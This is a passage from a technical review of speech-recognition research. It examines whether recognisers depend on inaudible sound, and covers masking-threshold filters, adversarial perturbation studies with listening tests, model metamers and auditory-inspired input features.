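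An "s", for example, has much of its energy at high frequencies. A recogniser that relied on the part above 5,000 Hz would be using sound that people can hear, even though they can usually follow the sentence without it.

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues removed the weaker components of speech, which seems to test whether recognisers depend on those sounds more directly than adding a perturbation does. They report that recognisers made many errors on the altered speech, while tests on Mechanical Turk found no statistically significant difference in how people perceived it and ordinary speech. But they chose the components by strength, not by a hearing threshold, so some may have been audible. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the change was inaudible. The recognisers may also have failed because the altered speech was unfamiliar. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition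 by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) describes a recogniser trained and used with a low-pass filter in front of it. It was about as accurate on ordinary speech as an unfiltered one, and harder to fool.

Eisenhofer and colleagues used two filters that differ in the same way. One removes components that are inaudible according to a model of hearing, while the other removes everything outside a chosen band of frequencies, including sound that people can hear. If only the band limit makes a recogniser harder to fool, the cause may have nothing to do with inaudible sound.

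A model might also use the same sound as people but with greater precision, detecting differences too small for them to notice. Raising the amplitude of one part of a loud vowel by 5%, for example, raises its level by about 0.4 dB, which most listeners would probably miss but a recogniser can measure. Every component of the vowel is audible, so a filter based on the masking threshold would not remove the difference.

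## Training a speech recogniser without inaudible sound

If recognisers depend on inaudible sound, removing it from ordinary recordings should cause errors. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried this in 2021 with Kaldi, the hybrid recogniser described earlier. They trained versions of it, called Dompteur, only on filtered speech and compared them with an ordinary recogniser. They attacked both kinds and had listeners rate the perturbed recordings. They accepted that some attacks would succeed but wanted those attacks to require noise loud enough for people to notice.

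### What the filter removes

The filter divides a recording into cells, each of which holds the level of the sound at one frequency in one short frame. It calculates a hearing threshold for every cell with the model of hearing from the MPEG-1 standard, which allows for masking by the rest of the recording. It then applies one rule:

keep the cell if S > H + Φ, otherwise set it to zero

Here S is the level of the sound in the cell, H is the threshold (both in decibels), and Φ is a margin that the researchers choose. If the threshold is 30 dB and Φ is 0, the filter silences a cell at 29 dB and keeps one at 31 dB. If Φ is 12, it silences everything up to 42 dB, including sounds with up to about four times the amplitude people need to hear them. A negative Φ keeps some of the inaudible sound.

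A separate band limit discards everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, whether or not people can hear it. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose these limits after training recognisers with 35 different pairs. The chosen pair gave the lowest word error rate, 5.55%, against 5.90% with no limits. The difference is only about 20 words in the whole test, and the lowest of 35 scores is probably partly due to luck. Kaldi retrained without sound above 4,000 Hz, the upper half of its range, made no more errors (5.87%) than with no limits, so it can evidently do without a lot of sound that people hear.

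The filter lets through tiny changes to loud sounds, such as the 5% change to a vowel described in the previous section. A recogniser trained on filtered speech can therefore still respond to inaudible changes in audible sound.

It is also uncertain how well the filter matches what people hear, because Eisenhofer and colleagues did not ask listeners to compare filtered speech with the original. But *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking* (Necciari, Balazs and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier test with 36 listeners, in which a similar filter, based on a simple masking model, could remove an average of 36% of a sound's components without an audible difference.

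However, the share of sound classed as inaudible depends heavily on the model of hearing. In *Hearing's Blind Spots*, Gupta (2026) applied two such models to synthetic speech. One, from the same family as the MPEG-1 model, classed 97.7% of the cells as inaudible. The other classed 29% as inaudible for one synthetic voice and 12% for another. Gupta concludes that the thresholds that gave the 97.7% figure were much too high. He also points out that two cells can mask each other, so removing both may be audible even if removing either one alone is not. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not state what share of the cells their filter removed. If their thresholds were also too high, some of the errors that followed came from losing audible sound.

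### The cross-test

The training material was about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. The test set had 333 sentences, which last about 42 minutes and contain roughly 5,600 words. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained each version of the recogniser three times and reported the best of the three. They then gave each version both ordinary and filtered speech, with Φ at 0:

| Recogniser | Errors on ordinary speech | Errors on filtered speech |
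|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Trained on filtered speech | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Trained on filtered speech, with the band limit | 6.33% | 6.10% |

The ordinary Kaldi recogniser made about 160 more errors when the filter removed sound that people supposedly cannot hear. The versions trained on filtered speech did about equally well with and without the filter. Eisenhofer and colleagues infer that ordinary Kaldi "heavily relies" on inaudible sound and that the retrained versions have learned not to use it.

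Chance cannot plausibly explain the increase from 5.90% to 8.74%. The increase is nearly six standard errors if every word is treated as an independent trial, and it is still large after allowing for errors that cluster in difficult sentences. Keeping only the best run may exaggerate the increase slightly, because if the researchers chose the run that happened to do best on ordinary speech, that run had no such advantage on filtered speech.

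### Lost information or unfamiliar gaps

The extra errors could mean that Kaldi had lost useful information, or only that filtered speech differed from its training data, as discussed in the previous section. Cells just below the threshold normally contain some faint sound, and the filter removes it, leaving holes in the spectrum that ordinary speech does not have. Because the recogniser works with logarithms, going from faint sound to none becomes a very large change in its input.

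Retraining on filtered speech partly separates the two explanations, because the recogniser learns from speech with the same gaps but still has no access to the missing sound. Its error rate was 6.50%, 0.60 percentage points above that of ordinary Kaldi on ordinary speech. Retraining removed almost four fifths of the increase caused by filtering, which suggests that most of the information Kaldi needed was still in the audible part.

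The results for larger margins make the same point more forcefully. Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained the recogniser for each value of Φ:

| Φ | Errors without the band limit | Errors with the band limit |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.90% | 5.55% |
| −3 dB | 6.06% | 5.83% |
| 0 dB | 6.50% | 6.10% |
| 3 dB | 6.68% | 6.13% |
| 6 dB | 6.72% | 6.45% |
| 9 dB | 6.75% | 6.68% |
| 12 dB | 7.62% | 7.37% |
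| 13 dB | 7.76% | 7.74% |
| 14 dB | 8.05% | 7.83% |

At a margin of 14 dB, the filter removes a good deal of sound that people can hear. Yet the recogniser trained for that margin had a lower error rate (8.05%) than ordinary Kaldi had when the filter removed only sound below the threshold (8.74%). The filter therefore raised the error rate more for the recogniser that had not been trained with it, even though it removed less sound.

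Filtering out inaudible sound probably makes the recogniser slightly less accurate. The error rate rises at every step in both columns of the table, which would be surprising if the filter did no harm. However, the 0.60-point difference between 5.90% and 6.50% amounts to about 34 words, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Eisenhofer and colleagues report only the best run for each setting, not how much the error rate varies between runs. Some of the loss may come from removing faint sound that helps the recogniser, and some from the filter switching cells on and off as they cross the threshold.

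The retrained recognisers' results on ordinary speech are harder to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliar input harms recognition. These recognisers had never received the faint sound that the filter removes, so ordinary speech should have been unfamiliar to them too. Yet one did slightly better on it and the other slightly worse, with a difference of fewer than 20 words in each case.

One possible answer is that the two changes are not equally far from what each recogniser was trained on. Filtered speech contains both empty cells and moderately loud ones, so a recogniser trained on it has examples on either side of a faint cell. Ordinary Kaldi's training data contains nothing like an empty cell. Training on speech with many empty cells may also make a network rely less on any one cell. This is speculation, but it means the cross-test can come out lopsided even if inaudible sound contains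 nothing useful.

Alternatively, ordinary Kaldi may use inaudible sound without needing it. The sound might repeat information in the audible part, and ordinary training would not discourage Kaldi from using it. If so, Kaldi would make more errors when that sound was removed, and retraining would teach it to use the audible part instead. The results fit this explanation as well as the one about gaps. For the three claims in the previous section, this means that retraining limits how much extra information the inaudible sound can contain, at least for this recogniser and this material, but does not show whether ordinary Kaldi depends on that sound.

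#### The same pattern in MP3 recordings

MP3 compression is a rough parallel, because it also uses a model of masking to decide what to discard. Borský (2016), in *Robust recognition of strongly distorted speech*, tested recognisers on compressed speech. His English experiments used Kaldi, the same 81 hours of training speech and the same test set. The results below come from an older statistical acoustic model, not a neural network.

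| Change to the speech | Unchanged speech | Changed speech, no retraining | Changed speech, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing filter, Φ = 0 | 5.90% | 8.74% | 6.50% |
| MP3 at 128 kilobits per second | 8.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| MP3 at 12 kilobits per second | 8.5% | 22.6% | 11.5% |

In all three cases, retraining removed roughly 80% to 90% of the extra errors. MP3 at 12 kilobits per second damages speech severely and audibly, so this pattern is not specific to inaudible sound. It seems to occur when a recogniser receives speech with parts missing and is then retrained on such speech.

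Borský also took recognisers trained on the full frequency range and tested them on Czech speech without its high frequencies. Removing everything above 6,000 Hz did not change his better system's error rate, but removing everything above 4,000 Hz raised it from 14.3% to 17.5%. Kaldi, retrained for the same 4,000 Hz limit in English, lost no accuracy. The comparison is loose because the languages and systems differ, but here too a recogniser made more errors without sound that a retrained one could do without.

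### A control with the gaps filled in

A better experiment would replace the inaudible sound in the same cells with random noise instead of silence, so that the recording would have no unnatural gaps. The researchers could set the noise in each cell to a level typical of inaudible sound in cells with a similar threshold. The noise would still be below the threshold, and it would carry no information about the words beyond what the audible sound already provides.

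They would then run ordinary Kaldi on the filled recordings without retraining it. An error rate close to 5.90% would mean that the gaps had caused the extra errors. If it stayed close to 8.74%, Kaldi would seem to depend on the details of inaudible sound.

If the noise matched the level of the removed sound in every cell, the control would be useless, because the recogniser measures those levels. Scrambling only the phase, which is the timing of each wave, would have the same problem, because the recogniser mostly discards phase. Listeners would also have to compare the filled recordings with the originals in a sensitive test, such as one that follows BS.1116, for the researchers to be sure that they had changed only inaudible sound.

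Another option is to train a recogniser on speech with random gaps unrelated to hearing thresholds. Its training would then include empty cells but also inaudible sound. If the hearing filter still caused many more errors than random gaps of similar size and level, unfamiliarity with empty cells would no longer be a good explanation for those errors.

Researchers who work on compressed speech have tried filling gaps with noise to improve recognition. Nouza, Cerva and Silovsky (2013), in *Adding controlled amount of noise to improve recognition*, report that MP3 compression and some speech-enhancement software leave gaps that significantly change the numbers a recogniser works with. They propose measuring the distortion in a recording and adding noise accordingly. *Spectrally selective dithering for distorted speech recognition* (Borsky, Mizera and Pollak, 2015) describes a more selective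 method that finds suppressed frequency bands and adds noise to those.

In his thesis, Borský reports large gains from adding noise when the damage was severe and the recogniser simple. On Czech speech compressed to 12 kilobits per second, adding uniform noise to the whole recording lowered the word error rate of his most basic system from 91% to 70%. For his most refined system of the same type, it fell from 31% to 27%. He chose the best of several noise levels, which slightly overstates the benefit. Random noise cannot restore lost words, and Borský suggests that it works mainly by making the input better suited to the recogniser's statistical model, and much less by repairing the spectrum.

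The selective method also helped a neural network, though less. At 12 kilobits per second, it lowered the network's error rate on Czech speech from 26.8% to 24.9%, compared with 17.2% for uncompressed speech. The noise therefore recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to compression. At 128 kilobits per second, where compression does little audible damage, it lowered the rate from 17.8% to 16.9%, slightly below the rate for uncompressed speech. Borský found a significant benefit for neural networks in Czech but not in English.

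These experiments make it plausible that gaps caused some of the errors in the cross-test, but they cannot establish how many, because compression does more than leave gaps. Borský's noise was also meant to improve recognition and did not have to stay below the hearing threshold.

### How much louder the perturbations became

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that their filter forces an attacker to add an average of 24.33 dB more noise, or about 270 times the energy. They attacked ordinary and filtered recognisers on the same 50 sentences, always trying to make the recogniser output "send secret financial report". The attacker knew everything about the filter and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. The table gives the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over the successful attacks. All the filtered recognisers also had the band limit.

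| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average ratio | Extra noise compared with the masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, perturbation not masked | 50 | 5.80 dB | 2.91 dB |
| Ordinary, perturbation masked | 37 | 8.71 dB | (baseline) |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB | 5.35 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 dB | 7.86 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB | 13.42 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB | 15.85 dB |
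| Filtered, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB | 24.33 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.71 dB | 22.42 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 | 0 | no successes | no successes |

The headline figure, for Φ = 12, compares the average of two successful attacks with the average of 37 others, so it is weak evidence of how much noise a typical recording would need. The low success rate is itself some evidence that the filter works as a defence. But a margin of 12 dB also removes audible sound, so neither result shows the effect of removing only inaudible sound.

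The Φ = 0 setting isolates the effect of removing inaudible sound, as far as the model of hearing is accurate. The attacker succeeded every time at this setting, but needed 5.35 dB more noise than the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, or about 3.4 times the energy. That comparison may overstate the filter's benefit, because the attack on the filtered recogniser took account of the filter but does not seem to have tried to keep the perturbation under the masking threshold. The unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi is a closer comparison, and the extra noise relative to it was only 2.44 dB.

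An attack that combined both methods might do better. It could make small changes to loud cells, where the speech would mask the changes and the filter would let them through. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the original masked attack against the filtered recognisers, and it never succeeded. However, that attack was not designed to get past the filter, so its failure shows only that the filter stops perturbations designed for a different system, which is much easier than stopping a well-informed attacker.

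With the filter set at the true threshold (Φ = 0), attackers did not consistently need more noise than in an unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. Their perturbations were 2.25 dB stronger when they started from birdsong instead of speech, but 3.09 dB weaker for music, where the attack also succeeded on all 50 recordings instead of 45.

The band limit doesn't seem to explain the extra noise. In a smaller experiment without the hearing filter, Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked recognisers with six different band limits, from 300–7,000 Hz to 500–3,000 Hz. The average ratio stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB, although attacks on the recognisers limited to 3,000 Hz succeeded only 11 or 12 times out of 20, compared with 17 to 20 for the others. The growth in noise with Φ must therefore come from the hearing filter, and most of it occurs after Φ enters the audible range.

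Every attack still worked at Φ = 0, where the inaudible cells had been removed, so most of Kaldi's vulnerability evidently came from the sound that remained. The rise in noise therefore does not show that the vulnerability of ordinary recognisers lies in those cells.

### The listening study

Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested whether people notice the stronger perturbations. They recruited 355 people on Mechanical Turk for a MUSHRA test with two speech recordings, two pieces of music and two recordings of birds. For each recording, listeners rated six versions from 0 to 100:

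- the original
- a masked perturbation against ordinary Kaldi
- perturbations against the filtered recogniser with Φ at 0, 6 and 12
- an anchor with even more noise

Participants had to use a computer, with either headphones or loudspeakers. The researchers excluded anyone who could not tell the anchor from the original. They don't report how many people they excluded, but probably 355 passed, because the analysis contains 4,259 ratings for each kind of sound, one fewer than 355 people would give.

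The listener screening was easy to pass because the anchor was so noisy. It combined the noise from all three attacks on the filtered recogniser, and its signal-to-noise ratio had to be at least 6 dB lower than any other version's. For speech, this meant that the noise had at least about 90 times the energy of the voice. A listener who can hear this noise has working equipment and is paying attention, but they might still miss a faint perturbation.

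A recording qualified for the study only if the attacks on all four recognisers had succeeded. Eisenhofer and colleagues then chose the recordings with the least noise at Φ = 12, which was a fair way to avoid exaggerating how bad the perturbations sound. For speech, though, they had no real choice, because only two attacks had succeeded at Φ = 12. Both perturbations had more than 20 times the energy of the speech, so listeners almost certainly noticed them.

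The main statistical test, an analysis of variance, showed that the six versions did not all have the same average rating (F(5, 12780) = 8,335.6, p < 0.001). Differences between the versions accounted for 76.5% of the variance in the ratings. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude from this that their filter forces perturbations into the audible range.

That conclusion does not follow from this test, because two of the six versions were the original and the anchor. Everyone in the analysis had already shown that they could tell those two apart, so a significant result was close to guaranteed. Imagine that listeners gave the original 100 on average, the anchor 0, and all four perturbed versions 50, with individual ratings that varied by a standard deviation of 16 points. The share of variance would be

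833 / (833 + 16²) ≈ 76.5%

where 833 is the variance of the six averages. This matches the published figure exactly, although in the example the filter made no difference to how the perturbations sounded.

A second, more informative analysis by Eisenhofer and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings, apparently with the six versions numbered in order from the original to the anchor. For speech, the line explained 82% of the variance. If listeners had rated all four perturbed versions alike, a straight line could have explained at most 71%, however well the listeners agreed. So the ratings of perturbed speech must have differed between recognisers, and they probably fell as Φ rose. The 76% for music supports the same conclusion, but the 69% for birdsong could have occurred whether or not the ratings differed.

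Neither analysis compares specific pairs of versions. The most useful comparison for the hearing filter would be between the perturbation against ordinary Kaldi and the one at Φ = 0, because only ordinary Kaldi had access to inaudible sound. Comparing the original with the perturbation against ordinary Kaldi would show whether people could already hear the masked attack, as they probably could in the study by Schönherr and colleagues. Eisenhofer and colleagues plot the ratings of people who used loudspeakers but give no averages or tests for these pairs.

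Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings than people with loudspeakers. The researchers suggest that headphones made everything sound better. Good headphones should also make faint noise easier to notice, so the higher ratings are a slight concern in a test of whether people hear noise. This probably matters little here because the perturbations were so strong.

### Newer recognisers

No other group seems to have published a repeat of the cross-test, and similar filtering experiments on current recognisers or audio language models are hard to find. The related work on filling gaps is also dated. *A Low-Complexity Speech Codec* (2025) notes that earlier results on adding noise at selected frequencies for speech recognition covered only outdated acoustic models, namely older statistical models and early neural networks.

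The result for Kaldi may not carry over to Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, which add up the energy in each of 80 or 128 frequency bands before the network receives it. If a masked component is 20 dB below a loud one in the same band, removing it lowers the total by about 1%, or 0.04 dB. Much of the inaudible sound would therefore barely affect the input, and the filter would matter mainly where a whole band is below the threshold, such as the high frequencies during a vowel. Gemma-4-12B works directly from the waveform, so its input still contains the masked components.

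Retraining a large recogniser from scratch on filtered speech would be expensive. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest adapting an existing model instead, though they did not try it. The control with filled gaps needs no retraining, so anyone who can run a recogniser could carry it out. It would be sensible to include sentences with unpredictable words, because a recogniser with a large language model as its decoder might guess a familiar sentence correctly even after losing sound it normally uses.

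The original cross-test may also be more informative with newer recognisers. Models such as Whisper were trained on large collections of internet recordings, many of which had probably been compressed as MP3s or in a similar format. They should therefore have had more exposure to gaps in the spectrum than a version of Kaldi trained on 81 hours of clean read speech. If the hearing filter still caused many extra errors, unfamiliarity with such gaps would be a less convincing explanation.

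## Comparing what models and people treat as the same sound

Perturbed speech exposes differences in sound that change a model's output but not what a person understands. Researchers can also look for differences that people plainly hear but that have no effect on a model.

| | A person hears the same word | A person does not hear that word |
|---|---|---|
| The model outputs the same word | The word in another voice | Many model metamers |
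| The model outputs something else | Perturbed speech | A different word |

A model metamer is an artificial sound that produces nearly the same internal response in a model as a natural sound does. The term comes from research on colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

### Making a metamer

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers from networks that process images and speech. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues extended the work in 2023, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their procedure for speech has four steps:

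1. Give the network a recording of a spoken word and store the response of one layer, a long list of numbers A.
2. Give it random noise and store the response of the same layer, A′.
3. Adjust the noise, without changing the network, to make A′ more like A. Repeat this 24,000 times.
4. Check that the two responses match closely and that the network outputs the same word for both sounds.

The quantity that the adjustments reduce is

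‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

which is the size of the difference relative to the size of the original response. The match is never perfect, so Feather, Leclerc and colleagues kept a metamer only if its response was far closer to the original's than chance would produce. They judged this against a million random pairs of recordings.

These networks pass information in one direction, so a sound that matches the original at one layer also matches it at every later layer, though earlier layers may respond quite differently to the two. For example, if a layer keeps only the average of two neighbouring values, the pairs (2, 8) and (5, 5) both become 5, and every later layer responds to them identically. A metamer can differ from the original in any way that the network has discarded by the chosen layer.

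Listeners then try to name the word in the metamer. Asking them whether it sounds identical to the original would be too strict, because people can recognise the same word in voices that sound different. If a network discards only information that people don't need to recognise words, people should still be able to recognise the words in its metamers.

### What listeners recognised

The 2023 speech experiments used two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Both begin with a fixed simulation of the ear's frequency analysis, called a cochleagram, followed by layers that learn from examples.

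Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers of 400 clips of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, each with a different word in the middle. Listeners on Mechanical Turk typed the word they heard and had to choose from 793 permitted answers, so a guess would almost never be right. Each person heard a given clip only once, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one layer, so they could not learn the word from a clearer version. About 20 people took part in each of six experiments. They recognised natural clips about as well as an earlier laboratory group, which scored 86%.

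In 2019, Feather and colleagues found that people could recognise metamers from early layers but not those from the deepest ones. In the 2023 results, people were also markedly worse at recognising metamers from the late layers of both networks. These late metamers sound like noise to people, although the networks still recognised the words in them.

The task may understate what listeners heard, as typed transcripts did for obfuscated commands. A forced choice between two words might show that people can make out something in metamers from late network layers, but the networks would still recognise far more in them than people do.

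### Why metamers are not evidence of inaudible cues

Metamers that people cannot recognise show that a model ignores differences people hear. This is good evidence of a mismatch between models and people, but not of reliance on inaudible sound, because a metamer can be as loud as ordinary speech and the test does not require any part of it to be faint or masked. To demonstrate that reliance, experiments with perturbed speech would have to show that a model responds to differences people do not hear.

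When the network finds a word in a metamer and people find none, the network may still be using a cue that people use in clear speech. The procedure that makes the metamer starts from noise and doesn't need to remove any part of it that doesn't affect the chosen layer. The network ignores the remaining noise, but people cannot, and it may make them miss the cue. Their failure to hear the word therefore doesn't show that the network uses sound they cannot hear.

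A model can also have one mismatch without the other. For example, a model that measured only a recording's average loudness would hardly react to a tiny perturbation, yet any two equally loud sounds would be metamers for it. By contrast, a layer that passed the waveform on unchanged would produce recognisable metamers, because only the original recording would match. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test therefore shows little on its own.

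### Changing the training or the architecture

Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable to people. This method trains the model to give the right answer despite adversarial perturbations, which are recomputed throughout training. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tried perturbing either the waveform or the cochleagram.

When networks were trained on adversarially perturbed waveforms, people recognised their metamers significantly better than those of an ordinary network in four of five comparisons. Training on perturbed cochleagrams improved recognition more, for both architectures. Random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit, so noise in the training data alone does not explain the improvement. Many metamers from late layers remained unrecognisable even after adversarial training.

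Across 17 speech networks, robustness to perturbations had a correlation of 0.63 with the recognisability of metamers. Most of this correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training, and there was no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained networks. In a larger set of 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. These data do not support the conclusion that metamers become clearer because the network is harder to fool.

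Another change is to reduce aliasing, which can occur when a network shrinks its data from layer to layer. If the network keeps every second value without smoothing first, a rapid fluctuation can leave the same values as a slow one. The same effect makes a wheel on film seem to turn backwards. In 2019, Feather and colleagues reduced aliasing in speech networks and found that people recognised more of the metamers, though not those from the deepest layers. In the 2023 experiments, two image networks were about equally hard to fool, but the one with less aliasing had much more recognisable metamers.

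Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested how well each speech network could predict brain scans of eight people who had listened to 165 natural sounds. Across the auditory cortex as a whole, prediction accuracy also had almost no correlation with how recognisable the metamers were (−0.06).

### Whether other models recognise the metamers

Models often fail to recognise each other's metamers, which is evidence against the idea that all models share a way of hearing that people lack. In a 2019 study, recognition by other networks fell at roughly the same layers as recognition by people. In 2023, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested metamers from 144 layers of speech networks and found a strong correlation between how well people and other networks recognised them. The metamers that people could not recognise were mostly ones that other networks also failed to recognise.

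Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of individual networks, so a noise-like metamer does not show how networks in general process speech. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognise, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. The speech networks all used the same simulated ear and one of only two architectures, so recognisers with less in common might recognise each other's metamers even less often.

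Perhaps people have individual quirks too, and would fail to recognise each other's metamers. Nobody can test this in the same way, because the procedure requires access to every internal response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues reply that changes in training and architecture greatly reduced their networks' quirks, so a recognition system need not have so many.

Researchers have begun to study human metamers indirectly. *MAME* describes a method that uses feedback from viewers to search for visual metamers. *Deep sound synthesis matched to brain activity* (2026) describes sounds synthesised to match activity recorded from the auditory cortex. These sounds were acoustically unlike natural speech and music but produced similar category responses in the brain and in behaviour. This is some evidence that people also treat very different sounds as alike, but a category such as speech or music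 is far broader than a single word.

Recent work on model metamers has mostly moved away from sound. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers from the late layers of individual image networks remain unrecognisable, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to graph neural networks. Nobody seems to have published a listening test with metamers from Whisper or a newer speech recogniser. The existing speech results come from networks that identify single words, so they may not apply to models that transcribe whole sentences.

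### Inputs modelled on the ear

If the mismatch began at the input, a recogniser might improve when its input more closely resembled what the ear sends to the brain. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, tested this by training the same recogniser with nine different inputs. They used a Conformer, a fairly modern design, and 960 hours of audiobooks. Two of the inputs, which compress the spectrum further, gave error rates above 8% on clean speech, and Shah and Raj left them out of the adversarial tests. The other seven were:

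- **Plain spectrogram:** the logarithm of the energy at each frequency, with no model of hearing.
- **Mel:** the usual input, with 80 bands on the Mel scale.
- **Gammatone:** 80 bands shaped like the ear's own filters, with a cube root instead of a logarithm.
- **Masked:** a spectrogram without the components below a calculated masking threshold.
- **Masked gammatone:** the same removal after the gammatone filters.
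- **Power-normalised:** gammatone bands with noise suppression and an imitation of temporal masking.
- **Difference of gammatones:** bands in which energy at neighbouring frequencies reduces the response. This imitates lateral suppression, an effect in hearing.

The natural-noise tests covered street and household sounds, echo, accents and many other distortions. The targeted attack was the masked attack by Qin and colleagues, applied to ten recordings. The last column gives its signal-to-noise ratio.

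| Input | Errors on clean speech | Rise in errors with natural noise | Ratio in targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spectrogram | 4.66% | 21.9 points | 15.0 dB |
| Mel | 5.25% | 23.7 points | 21.3 dB |
| Gammatone | 4.65% | 20.0 points | 15.2 dB |
| Masked | 5.71% | 26.8 points | 10.8 dB |
| Masked gammatone | 5.02% | 22.2 points | 10.1 dB |
| Power-normalised | 5.69% | 22.8 points | 13.4 dB |
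| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 21.0 points | 8.6 dB |

Gammatone bands gave the best results on clean speech and in natural noise. The difference of gammatones protected best against the targeted attack, which needed about 19 times as much noise power as it did with the mel input. Errors under an untargeted attack also rose least with the difference of gammatones.

How closely each input matches human hearing does not explain this ranking. Under the untargeted attack, the plain spectrogram came second, ahead of the gammatone and masked inputs, and the mel input came last even though it is based partly on human pitch perception. Under the targeted attack, the plain spectrogram and the gammatone bands performed almost equally.

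The results also don't suggest that inaudible sound was the main weakness. The difference of gammatones removes nothing below a hearing threshold, so an inaudible component can still alter the response of a nearby band. The masked inputs do remove such components, and the targeted attack had to add more noise to succeed against those inputs. But that attack hides its changes below the masking threshold, where the masked inputs delete sound. Under the untargeted attack, the gammatone input performed about the same with and without masking.

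The masked inputs may also look more robust than they are. Abruptly setting components to zero can obstruct the calculations an attack depends on without making the recogniser harder to fool. Shah and Raj suspect this happened with the masked spectrogram, where the attack added a lot of noise and the resulting transcript still had a 19% word error rate against the target phrase.

Removing masked sound from the gammatone input raised the error rate on clean speech from 4.65% to 5.02%. As in the Kaldi retraining experiment, the loss was small when the recogniser was trained without that sound. Some of the loss may come from removing audible sound as well, because Shah and Raj simplified the masking model by letting every frequency mask its neighbours, which probably sets the threshold too high.

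The difference-of-gammatones input lost its advantage in natural noise when the recogniser had 104 million parameters instead of 13 million. In the larger recogniser, errors rose least with the mel input on all three speech collections, two English and one Spanish. The targeted attack still had to add more noise with the difference of gammatones, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.6 dB compared with 25.1 dB for mel.

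Shah and Raj did not test their perturbations on listeners. They consider a perturbation very perceptible at a speech-to-perturbation ratio of 8.6 dB and possibly imperceptible at 21.3 dB, but Ettenhofer and colleagues' listening test showed that this ratio is a poor guide to how perceptible masked perturbations are.

### Errors on less artificial sounds

Networks that fail on metamers can still make mostly the same mistakes as people on ordinary speech. In *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reveals the Role of Context*, Elbanna and McDermott (2025) played synthesised non-words to people and to two versions of a network with a simulated ear, so neither the people nor the networks could rely on vocabulary. People got 31% of the speech sounds wrong, and the networks got 33% and 35% wrong. The networks also struggled with the sounds that people found hard, with correlations of 0.93 and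 0.97, and both people and networks confused similar sounds.

The network's errors were less like people's when Elbanna and McDermott removed the layers that combine information over time. They were most like people's when the network could use both earlier and later sound. The resemblance therefore depended on context as well as on the simulated ear.

Two other studies also found agreement between networks and people. In *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, a network given simulated input from a healthy auditory nerve recognised words in noise about as well as people with normal hearing. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a network to follow one talker among several, but not to imitate people, and it tended to fail where people did.

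If a network relied heavily on inaudible cues, the speech sounds it found easy might differ from those people find easy. Errors that match people's are weak evidence against such reliance, because an inaudible cue could occur alongside an audible one and be hard to use in the same cases.

A network given ear-like input can also outperform people. *Modeling the impact of cochlear nerve degeneration on speech recognition performance* describes two networks that identified 25 distorted words from simulated nerve responses. People scored no more than about 70% on the same material. One network levelled off below 80%, while the other quickly passed 90%, probably by using quirks of the data that a biological system would not exploit. These are training scores, so the better network may have memorised examples. Its input had already passed through a simulated ear, so a score above the human level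 doesn't by itself imply that the network used inaudible sound.

Training seems to matter more than an ear-like input. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) asked people and models whether everyday sounds such as coughing were present in a recording. In scenes with one to five sounds, a simulated ear followed by a simple classifier differed from people by 1.33 units of d′. A network with the same simulated ear differed by 0.44, or 0.42 after training on a much larger collection. A similarly trained network with a mel input matched people about as closely, differing by 0.39.

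All the models performed worse than people on distorted sounds, especially when filters removed part of the frequency range. Alavilli and McDermott suggest that people have more experience of such filtering, for example from hearing sounds through walls. Models may therefore depend more than people do on audible parts of the spectrum, and this could be mistaken for dependence on inaudible sound.

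Speech recognisers also make different kinds of mistakes from people. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* tested Arabic speech at four noise levels:

| Listener or system | Words left out | Words substituted | Words inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with normal hearing | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Whisper | 7% | 18% | 19% |

People more often left out words they could not hear, while Whisper more often output words that nobody had said. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) also reports that a leading recogniser invented absurd phrases. The recogniser's accuracy fell below 50% at a noise level where people remained near 100%. The invented words probably come more from what recognisers have learned about language than from any difference between what they and people can detect.

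Tests of newer speech models on tasks other than transcription give mixed results. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) found that models partly agree with people about which voices sound alike, depending on how researchers configure them. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models share the human tendency to match "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with pointed ones. One model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, called "bouba" rounded in 90% of trials, but it also called "kiki" rounded in 84%. It distinguished the two words only weakly (d′ of about 0.3), and most of its apparent agreement with people came from a preference for the answer "rounded".
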